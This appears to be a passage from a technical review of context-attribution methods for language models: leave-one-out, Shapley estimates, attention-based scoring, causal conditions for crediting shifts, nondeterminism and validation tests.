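| Adaptive choice | 0.676 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| SHAP | 0.614 | 0.843 | 0.803 |
| ContextCite | 0.591 | 0.801 | 0.579 |
| Random ranking | 0.062 | 0.224 | 0.240 |

The adaptive method's advantage over SHAP is clearest on HotpotQA and absent on the news summaries. Pan and colleagues report that it needs up to 30 per cent fewer runs than existing methods to reach the same quality. They warn that it can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early, and that the other methods may do better when the number of runs is not limited.

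The method still assumes that the sentences' effects add up. Pan and colleagues argue that it captures interactions indirectly, through a matrix that records which sentences it has tested together. But the formula that updates this matrix uses only the list of included sentences, not the resulting probability, so the results affect the matrix only by influencing which subsets are tested next. The method may be particularly weak on redundant sentences, because once both copies seem useful, it will usually include both and rarely test the context without either.

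### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the goal and reduce its cost with several shortcuts.

- *Caching.* Two prompts that begin with the same text require the same computations up to the point where they differ. If the model stores these results, a run without the fiftieth sentence can reuse those for the first 49 and start computing at the fifty-first. This should halve the work on average, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast without changing the scores, apart from rounding errors.
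- *Searching by paragraph.* The researcher first removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effects, and then tests the sentences within them. In HotpotQA, a paragraph's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
- *A smaller model.* A small model from the same family scores the large model's response. For Llama models, the sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. For a 1-billion-parameter model the correlation was 0.88, with about one-seventieth of the computation.
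- *A smaller model as a filter.* The small model discards most of the sentences, and the large one scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences, they included 85 per cent of those with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and scoring the context took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. At that speed, however, the rankings' agreement with people's annotations of the important sentences in HotpotQA fell by 10 per cent, and the methods agreed less well with the large model's own leave-one-out scores than with the annotations. A small model may also depend on a sentence whose content the large model already learned in training.

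The paragraph search can change how the method treats redundant sentences. If two copies of a sentence are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph has little effect, so the search may discard both. If the search discards only one, the remaining copy has no duplicate in the shortened context, and removing it will seem to have the full effect. Exact leave-one-out would give both copies a score near zero.

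Liu and colleagues compare all the methods, including ContextCite, by how well they reproduce leave-one-out scores. This is a fair test of their shortcuts, but it disadvantages ContextCite, whose scores have a different purpose. When two passages repeat each other, a method that gives both a high score would score worse in this comparison, because removing either passage alone has little effect.

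### A number of runs that does not grow with the prompt

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for leave-one-out. Under a condition on the model, their algorithm estimates every piece's leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, with a probability of 0.99. The number of runs is proportional to

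√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and does not depend on the length of the prompt. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, which has to be multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. If the prompt has fewer pieces than this number, it is simpler to remove them one at a time.

The method treats removal as gradual. Each piece has a setting w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which controls how much the model can attend to it. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function of the settings, which a Taylor expansion expresses as a sum of terms of increasing order. First-order terms give the effect of slightly reducing attention to each piece, and second-order terms involve products of two settings.

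A standard calculation called backpropagation gives all the first-order terms at once. The second-order terms form a table A with an entry for every pair of pieces, which would be too large to compute in full. But removing only piece i involves just one entry of that table, A(i, i). To estimate it, the algorithm chooses a random number g for each piece and computes the products

Σ A(i, j) g(j),

where the sum runs over all pieces j. One calculation gives these sums for every i. Multiplying the sum for piece i by the complex conjugate of g(i) and averaging over many random choices leaves only A(i, i), because the random numbers for different pieces are independent and the other products average to zero. The algorithm handles higher orders in a similar way. It then runs the model directly for the few pieces whose estimates are the noisiest.

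The condition on the model is called stability. Let T(r) stand for all the coefficients of order r, and let its size be the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires that

size of T(r) ≤ α(B) / B^r

for every positive number B and every order r, where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. Higher-order terms must therefore shrink fast enough to ignore after a certain point. The condition also limits the sum of squares over all the pieces, however many there are, so only a limited number of pieces can have noisy estimates. This is why a longer prompt does not need more runs.

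Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about the model only through runs of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. But each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it has to calculate derivatives of several orders.

Liaw and colleagues ran a small experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about a heat-sensitive coating from a prompt with 12 short passages, only the seventh of which contained the answer. The size of the coefficients fell with each order through the fourth, as stability requires. But they kept the seventh passage in place for this measurement, having found its effect by removing it. The experiment does not show whether the condition holds for the passage that mattered most, or for long prompts. They describe it as a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages one by one may be faster.

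Even with perfect accuracy, the method would estimate leave-one-out values, so it would give redundant passages almost no credit.

### Estimates without rerunning the model

Other methods use information from inside the model to avoid most of the reruns. One option is to use attention weights, which record how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. Their average over all heads predicts the effects of ablations well in some models but badly in others, such as Phi-3.5-mini.

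Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improve on the average by learning which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, calculates

score(i) = Σ θ(h) × attention of head h to piece i,

where the sum runs over all the heads. The attention is the total over the tokens in the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients θ, they removed random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, with 32 ablations for each, and chose the values that best predicted the changes in log-odds. The coefficients then stay the same for every new prompt.

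Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 responses with 32 runs each. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one additional run. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, and training it on a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as training it on the target task. AT2 also worked when the pieces were sentences of the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

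ContextCite removes text by deleting it from the prompt, whereas AT2 masks it so that the model cannot attend to it. Deletion moves the remaining text closer together. Masking keeps every token in its place but leaves a gap in the position numbers, and as described earlier, such gaps can themselves harm a model's performance. The two methods may therefore give different effects for the same sentence.

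Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. Backpropagation computes this for all tokens at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses gradients to separately measure each token's influence on a chosen logit, the whole next-token distribution and the model's confidence. Removing a sentence is a larger change, so gradients can mispredict its effect. For example, when the answer's probability is already close to 1, a token can have a small gradient even if removing it would make the probability collapse. In the tests of AT2, the gradient method was less accurate than the learned attention scores and took at least eight times as long.

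An earlier paper, *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023), rewrites the model's final internal state as an exact sum of contributions from the input tokens. Subtracting one token's contribution and recalculating the probabilities gives an estimate of its effect from a single run of the model. The sum uses the attention weights from the full prompt, but the model would distribute its attention differently if the token were absent. If one of two redundant sentences were removed, for example, the model could attend more to the other, and the subtraction does not account for this.

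### Information passed along a conversation

Redundancy is common in long conversations because assistants restate what they have read. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance record the assistant had looked up, but the assistant had already combined these facts in an earlier message. Removing the customer's original message leaves that summary in place, so the claim may remain just as probable. In this example, an attention-based method gave its highest score to a notice confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance.

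Tang and colleagues collected 685 conversations between users and assistants with access to tools. Language models traced 3,970 claims in these conversations to their original sources, and people checked the results. In one test, ContextCite, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64 ablations, found only 41 per cent of the original sources in a set of conversations with a median of 77 sentences. Tang and colleagues suggest that this happened because there were fewer ablations than sentences, which makes the regression "underdetermined by construction". LASSO then gives only a few sentences non-zero weights.

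The number of steps between the source and the claim seems to matter more than the number of runs. Among sources within four turns of the claim, averaged attention found 65 per cent of those one step away but only 30 per cent of those two or three steps away. A shortage of runs is probably not the main reason for the poor results, since ContextCite has worked with 32 runs for 98 sentences when only a few of the sentences mattered. Methods that fit no regression to the conversation also did badly, with averaged attention finding 35 per cent of the sources and AT2 finding 45 per cent.

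Tokengeist traces a claim back through earlier messages. It applies an attribution method to the claim, takes the highest-scoring earlier messages, and applies the same method to any that the assistant wrote. When it reaches a tool's output, it moves to the message in which the assistant called that tool. It stops at messages from the user or the system. With the same 64 ablations at each step, tracing raised the share of sources ContextCite found from 41 to 84 per cent. It raised AT2's share from 45 to 93 per cent. ContextCite took an average of 23 seconds per claim on one graphics processor, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the attention-based methods.

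These percentages measure agreement with an annotated record of where the information came from. That record can include a source whose removal would not change the final claim because the assistant's later summary contains the same facts. Leave-one-out would correctly score that source's effect on this prompt as zero, but the test would count this as a miss.

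## What must hold before the shift can be credited to the insertion

Every method of dividing an effect among pieces of context starts from differences between runs of a model. A researcher can always calculate such a difference, but can credit it to the inserted text only if certain conditions hold. A claim about one property of the text requires additional conditions, and a claim about texts in general requires even more.

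| Claim | Condition | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The inserted text caused the shift | Everything else in the prompt is identical | Only the prompt with a document says "Use the document" |
| | The computation is repeatable | Other users' requests change the rounding in one run |
| | Both probabilities come from the same point in the reply | One reply starts with the answer, the other with "According to" |
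| One property of the text caused it | The control differs in nothing else that matters | Only the false statement names the city in the question |
| | The model could plausibly meet both texts | A gender swap produces a man with ovarian cancer |
| The effect holds in general | The texts and queries represent those the claim is about | Short template sentences stand in for news articles |

Each claim also needs the conditions of the claims above it.

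### The same prompt, read at the same point

Software can change a prompt without the researcher noticing. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation describes a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models send requests to Claude. The service moves every system message (an instruction from the developer instead of the user) to the start of the conversation, so a researcher who inserted one just before the query would measure its effect at the start instead. The service also ignores the random seed setting without returning an error.

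Inserting context can also change the query's own tokens. Many tokenisers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space, so "The soup needs more" may begin with a different token once a sentence precedes it. Starting the query on a new line in both prompts usually prevents this.

The third condition fails when the insertion changes how the reply begins. Suppose a chat model answers a question with "Paris" as its first word 90 per cent of the time. With an encyclopedia article inserted, it starts with "According to the article" 80 per cent of the time and then always says Paris. The probability of "Paris" as the first token has fallen to at most 20 per cent, although the model has become more certain of the answer. Supplying the same opening words for the reply with and without the article avoids this problem.

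### Repeatable computation

A fixed model in principle gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same prompt, but rounding can change them. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because 257 has no exact representation and rounds down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

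Companies process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may order and group the additions differently depending on the batch's size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this as a primary reason identical requests get different results.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same question. They gave ten exam questions to four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, running each question 50 times in batches with 1 to 15 other questions. They compared the ten most probable tokens at each step until the replies diverged. For about 90 per cent of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities across runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1 per cent, the gap reached 5 points. Larger batches increased the variation,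 but processor type and, in a separate test, model size made little difference.

Most of the tokens in that comparison were improbable, so it understates how much the probability of a closely contested answer varies. The probabilities varied most between about 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. This fits the earlier point that a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when the probability is near 0.5. A log-odds change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 but a probability of 0.001 by only 0.0001. A researcher who studies rare tokens on the log-odds scale still sees the full change of 0.1.

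Higher numerical precision reduces the variation, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specialised software that gives identical results whatever the batch. A researcher who controls neither can run the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much its probabilities vary. Alternating between runs with and without the insertion also helps, because if all the baseline runs were done at night and all the others at a busy time of day, the batches could differ systematically, and averaging would not remove the difference.

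### A control that differs only in the property

A prompt can express a property, such as a patient's gender, in several ways, just as a medical treatment can come in several versions. Crediting a shift to the property assumes that every version has the same effect, which statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. That assumption can fail if the choice of wording itself affects the model's predictions.

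Yang and colleagues list three responses from the causal inference literature. The researcher can define the edit more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across different wordings, or estimate an average effect over wordings. Defining the edit more narrowly also narrows the claim, for example from "the effect of gender" to "the effect of replacing *he* with *she* in these notes".

The control must also change a similar amount of text. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each patient could manage at home. The model's answer changed in 6 per cent of cases when the paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the tokens, and in 14 per cent of cases when it altered 60 per cent of them. A control paraphrase much heavier than the edit being tested could therefore hide a real effect, and a much lighter one could create a false effect.

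Researchers re-examined a test of discrimination in decisions about people, using matched paraphrases as the control. Changing the person described to a Black person raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from a paraphrase that changed as many tokens. This does not prove that the models ignore race, because a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes it harder to detect an effect of race.

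### Omitted-variable bias

A researcher who collects existing texts instead of writing matched pairs faces a larger version of the same problem. Suppose a statement's falsity has no effect on a candidate token's log-odds, but the token's presence in the statement raises them by 2. If 80 per cent of the false statements in a collection contain the token and only 30 per cent of the true ones do, false statements will appear to raise the log-odds by 2 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 1 more than true ones. This is omitted-variable bias, in which the estimate includes the effect of a feature that the analysis leaves out.

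Lin and colleagues analyse this bias in estimates of how texts affect readers. Their method summarises everything in a text except the property under study as a list of numbers, s. One model, g(a, s), predicts the reader's response Y, where a is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for texts without it. A second model estimates the probability that a text with summary s has the property. The method uses these probabilities to weight the texts so that the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups. In the simplest version, the weight γ is 1/P(a | s), with a minus sign for texts that lack the property.

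Two quantities describe how well this works:

- fidelity: σ² = average of (Y − g(a, s))²
- overlap: ν² = average of γ(a, s)²

Smaller values are better for both. Fidelity measures how accurately the summary and the property predict the response. Overlap is good when texts of every kind occur both with and without the property. The average squared weight is 4 if half the texts with a given summary have the property, but about 101 if 99 per cent do, because the few texts without it must represent all the others.

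The error that comes from omitted information is at most

σ × ν × C_Y × C_D,

where the researcher chooses C_Y and C_D to represent how much the missing information would improve the predictions and the weights. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by σν gives the robustness value. With an estimate of 0.10, σ = 0.5 and ν = 2, it is 0.10, so the sign of the effect is secure against omitted information as long as C_Y × C_D is below 0.10.

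A more detailed summary usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap, because the added detail may reveal whether the text has the property. Lin and colleagues saw this trade-off in Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, where they knew the true effects of ten categories of words. As they raised the number of other categories in the summary from two to nine, fidelity improved, overlap worsened and the estimates moved closer to the truth.

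They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the reference. One detailed summary, from a language model called MPNet, had very poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 numbers improved both the overlap and the estimate. For another summary, the estimated effect would keep its sign even if the summary omitted about as much information as is lost by hiding the drug names and body weights. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals for all the summaries included zero, so a good robustness value does not guarantee that the sample is large enough.

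Lin and colleagues did not test this framework on a language model's output, so applying it there is an inference. The log-odds of a candidate token would replace the reader's response. Omitted-variable bias should arise in the same way, because it comes from features that occur together in the texts. Differences between readers disappear when one fixed model processes every text.

Language models also increasingly generate the texts used in such studies. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) varies features of generated text by steering a model's internal activations. It finds that simple estimates of the effects are still significantly biased, because the text mixes the feature with other information. To correct this bias, it uses residualisation, which removes the part of one variable that another predicts.

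Writing both versions of a text gives a researcher better overlap than a collection of existing texts may offer, but some versions make no sense. For example, swapping the gender of a patient with ovarian cancer creates a contradiction, and the shift would include the model's response to that contradiction. The medical study that Yang and colleagues re-examined left out medical conditions like this. A language model returns probabilities for any text, so the researcher has to check plausibility separately.

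### Total and direct effects

Even a suitable pair of insertions can affect the output by more than one route. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) separates two routes in older models that decide whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each pair differ in a single word or phrase. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" implies "There's a cat on the machine", because a PC is a kind of machine.

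The total effect of the inserted words was measured by changing them so that the correct answer changed too. For example, replacing "pc" and "machine" with "tree" and "fruit tree" changes the answer, because a pc is a machine but a tree need not be a fruit tree. The total effect includes every route by which the words influence the prediction.

For the direct effect of the wording, they changed the words but kept the relation between them. "There are no students yet" implies "There are no first-year students yet", and "There are no people yet" implies "There are no women yet". The correct answer is the same for both pairs, so a model that relied only on the relation and the surrounding sentence would not change its prediction. In symbols,

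total effect = E[Y | new words] − E[Y | old words]

direct effect = Σ P(r) × ( E[Y | new words, r] − E[Y | old words, r] ),

where Y is the prediction, E is an average and the sum runs over the possible relations r. In the results, larger numbers mean larger changes in the prediction.

| Model | Direct effect of the wording | Total effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 0.34 | 0.61 |
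| RoBERTa with extra training on logical inference | 0.28 | 0.75 |

BERT's predictions changed almost as much when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, so a researcher who measured only the total effect of 0.35 might wrongly credit it to the relation between the words.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total does not give the exact effect of the relation, because Rozanova and colleagues could not change the relation without also changing the words, and they drew the examples for the two measurements separately. A large total effect can also come from the model following a faulty rule. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa answers "implies" whenever the first word names a narrower category than the second, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

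### From a sample to a general claim

An effect measured without error on one set of prompts may not hold for another. RoBERTa scored 94 per cent on a standard inference test, but it was among the models least responsive when a change in the surrounding sentence should have reversed its answer. A sample with few such cases would have hidden this weakness.

The average effect also depends on which texts the claim is about. In an invented example, a property raises a token's probability by 0.30 in formal texts and 0.05 in informal ones. If half of all texts are formal, the average effect over all texts is 0.175. If 90 per cent of the texts that have the property are formal, the average effect among those texts is 0.275. Lin and colleagues define both averages and note that the second needs less overlap, because it requires a counterpart only for texts that have the property.

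### What a valid attribution leaves open

When all these conditions hold, the researcher knows that the insertion caused the shift but not how. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which changes a model's input and observes its output, from intrinsic interpretability, which inspects and changes its internal states. Measuring a shift is behavioural. As in the soup example, a rise in one token's logit can produce the same probabilities as a fall in the others. So if the sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" shifts a model's answer from "Berlin" to "Munich", the cause could be copying from the prompt or weaker recall of the fact. Jin and her co-workers traced how such processes compete by examining logits inside the model and modifying its attention.

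A shift also doesn't show whether the model interpreted the prompt differently or only chose different words. Yang and colleagues note that an edit can be well defined as a change of tokens while its effect on the model's reading remains undetermined. This limitation applies to the redefinition experiment, because a simple rule for substituting one word for the other could explain its results. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", asking how many legs a letter has would be more informative, because the answer "four" uses neither word.

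Finally, the probability of an answer given at once may differ from its probability after the model has reasoned. If r is a possible reasoning text, then

p(a | c, q) = Σ p(r | c, q) × p(a | r, c, q),

where p(a | c, q) now means the probability that a is the final answer, and the sum runs over all reasoning texts. The inserted context c can change the reasoning as well as the answer that follows it. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument ending "so the answer is B". As with the airline assistant's summary in the previous section, removing the hint while keeping the argument would show almost no direct effect, even if the hint caused the whole argument. To measure the total effect, the researcher has to let the model reason afresh in both conditions and compare many final answers.

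### Access to the probabilities

For many commercial models, sampling answers is the only option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer versions did not return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. Access can also end during a study. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user wrote that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that day and now produced an error.

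An interface that reports log-probabilities may do so for only a few tokens. OpenAI's returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If a candidate token is missing from that list before the insertion, its probability could be anything up to that of the twentieth token. Suppose the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, and the candidate appears with a probability of 0.05 after the insertion. The candidate's log-probability has then risen by at least 3.9 (the natural log of 50), and possibly by much more.

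Anthropic's compatibility service returns no log-probabilities and gives only one answer per request, so a researcher has to estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,500 requests for each version of the prompt. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the service also fixes top-p at 0.99, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 99 per cent of the distribution. Tokens in the remaining 1 per cent never appear, so an insertion could multiply the probability of one of them by ten without changing the sampled answers.

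Researchers can avoid these limits by running a model whose weights are public, which lets them read the logit of every token. The result then applies to that model, and extending it to a commercial model requires assuming that both respond to the insertion in the same way.

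## Testing whether an attribution is right

Researchers rarely know how much each part of a prompt affected the model's next-token probabilities, so a wrong attribution can look as convincing as a right one. One way to test an attribution method is to run it on cases where the correct result is already known.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Insert text that should do nothing | No shift | Part of the measured effect comes from inserting any text at all |
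| Plant a passage that determines the answer | The passage gets most of the credit | The method can't find the source in prompts of this kind |
| Reword the prompt but keep its meaning | Similar scores | The scores depend on the wording |
| Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights | A clearly different result | The result doesn't depend on what the model learned |

### An insertion that should do nothing

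Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used nonsense as a placebo in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, inserting 10,000 tokens of words built from random letters before the questions. For each question, they sampled 20 answers without the nonsense and 20 with it, two for each of ten nonsense texts. The table shows four of the results, on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and the harder science questions of GPQA.

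| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Average size of change per question | Average fall in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy usually changed little because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Some of the change on each question is due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even with identical prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers to prompts without nonsense, and subtracted it from the last two columns. The corrected figures may still understate the effect of a single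 insertion, because each question's change is an average over ten texts, and some could have raised accuracy while others lowered it.

The placebo has to be tested on the same model and the same questions as the real insertion. On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes had an average correlation of 0.00 with another's. Changes tended to be larger on questions where the model was already uncertain (a correlation of 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured on separate samples), but uncertainty didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse.

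A placebo must also resemble the insertion. In the earlier example from Kukreja and colleagues, the false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6, while a sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3 and the single word "Calculator" by 0.2. The false claim therefore seems to account for nearly all of the drop when the placebo is the single word, but almost none of it when the placebo is the sentence.

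Blank or masked text isn't a safe placebo either. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* showed that both can lower accuracy more than readable filler does.

The effect of inserted context also depends on its position. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) inserted meaningless tokens at four places in prompts for mathematics problems. Performance improved only when the tokens came between the system prompt and the question. When they came at the end of the prompt, the model repeated them and accuracy fell to zero.

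### A planted passage

The opposite test uses a passage that must be the source of the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed a version for long prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in unrelated text and asked for the password. The place is invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. After checking that the model answered correctly, they applied each attribution method and calculated the share of the total credit that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. They counted all other credit as an error.

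They tested Llama-2-7B on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on prompts of up to 10,000. The six existing methods in the full comparison included gradients, Shapley estimates and AT2, the method described earlier that learns which attention heads to trust. These are some of the results for Mistral:

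| Method | Credit to relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Credit to relevant text, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley estimates) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation (new method) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods gave between 94 and 99 per cent of the credit to irrelevant text in both models. A heat map of such scores would mislead a reader who added up the credit for whole sections of the prompt.

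These totals understate how informative the individual scores are. The relevant text makes up only 0.7 per cent of the longest prompts, so small scores on thousands of other tokens can add up to more than the relevant text receives. On average, AT2 gave each relevant token about 3 times as much credit as an irrelevant one in 1,000-token prompts and about 8 times as much in 10,000-token prompts, so by this measure it got better at picking out the relevant text as the prompt grew. The rankings also appear useful in a separate test on a question-answering benchmark. When the researchers deleted the 90 per cent of tokens that AT2 ranked lowest, Qwen3-14B still answered 56.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 3.6 per cent under the equal-credit baseline.

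The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. The placebo experiments show that irrelevant text can change a model's probabilities, so some of the credit the test counts as an error may be correct. Removing the unrelated text and measuring the probability of "Yin" again would show how much of it is.

The new method adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives. It searches for the biases that make the answer most probable, with a penalty that keeps them small, and uses each token's bias as its score. The score measures how much a token could influence the answer if the model attended to it more, which may differ from how much it actually did. When a prompt contained three conflicting passwords, the models consistently favoured the first. Directing more attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14 to 40 per cent, enough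 to overtake the first. A passage that the model had largely ignored could therefore receive a high score.

### When the model already knows the answer

Real documents often contain answers that a model can already predict without them, a problem that an invented password avoids. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 without a document and 0.90 with it. A method based on removing the document will give it a score near zero, even if it contains the full answer. An irrelevant document could get the same score.

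Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling what a model had learned. They trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and held out a second collection. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they selected three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled them and had GPT-4o join them into one document. They then applied four attribution methods: ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which combines a search through the context with leave-one-out scores.

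They first checked the rankings on the original models, before the extra training. Let A be a model's accuracy under a given condition. For the passages that a method ranks highest,

sufficiency = [A(top passages only) − A(no context)] / [A(full context) − A(no context)]

necessity = [A(full context) − A(top passages removed)] / [A(full context) − A(no context)].

On Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first had a sufficiency of 0.57 and a necessity of 0.07. Alone, it provided over half of the full context's benefit, but removing it reduced that benefit only slightly, presumably because other passages contained similar information. Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures as the square root of their product, which is 0.20 here. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of nine settings, with values between 0.43 and 0.70.

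They then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. With their settings, two random orderings of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so the lowest results are close to chance. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after training, while those from TokenShapley, which relies on the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

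The low agreement shows that attribution scores depend on the model as well as the document, but learning the facts may not be the only cause. ContextCite tests random subsets of the context, so its rankings can vary between two runs on the same model. Training can also change how a model uses context in general. Repeating the analysis on an unchanged model and on one trained on unrelated texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the new knowledge.

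Finally, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training texts. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without context after training but not before. They converted each method's scores into labels, assuming that a relevant passage with little effect is probably one the model already knows. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new information if it received more than an equal share of the credit, and as already learned otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's score with how much of the response the model could produce without context. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, since half of the passages came from each collection.

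This is a hard test for any method based on removal. The trained model can already answer all of the selected questions without context, so removing a new passage may have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The result does show that a low score doesn't prove a document is irrelevant. A run with no context would show whether the model could already answer the question.

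Attribution methods that remove text to measure its effect can give a score near zero to information the model already knows, even when the document supports the answer. The usual evaluations don't expose this problem because they are also based on removals. On three standard datasets, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removing text well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.97. A score near zero is correct if the question is what would happen without the document, but it is a mistake to use that score to decide whether the document supports the answer.

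### Agreement across paraphrases

To test whether an attribution depends on wording, the researcher rewrites the inserted passage without changing its meaning and recalculates the scores. If the scores differ, the method may be unstable, or the model may respond differently to the new wording. To find out which, the researcher removes the passage from each version of the prompt and measures how much the answer's probability falls. If it falls by the same amount in both, the method is unstable. Otherwise, the attribution applies only to a particular wording.

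The wording of the query should also be varied, because a model may output a fact for one wording but not another. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, therefore test for stored knowledge with three kinds of prompt and count a fact as known if the model produces it in response to any of them. A researcher who used only one kind might credit a document with supplying a fact that the model had already stored.

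Agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is right. A method that always gave the last sentence all the credit would agree perfectly across paraphrases.

### The same analysis on a random model

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two tests that an attribution method should pass, both first proposed for image classifiers. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on data with shuffled labels. The attribution should change in both cases. If it doesn't, the method isn't explaining what the model learned. A method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

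*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a neural network is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against other explanations, including the possibility that a random network would give the same result. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance.

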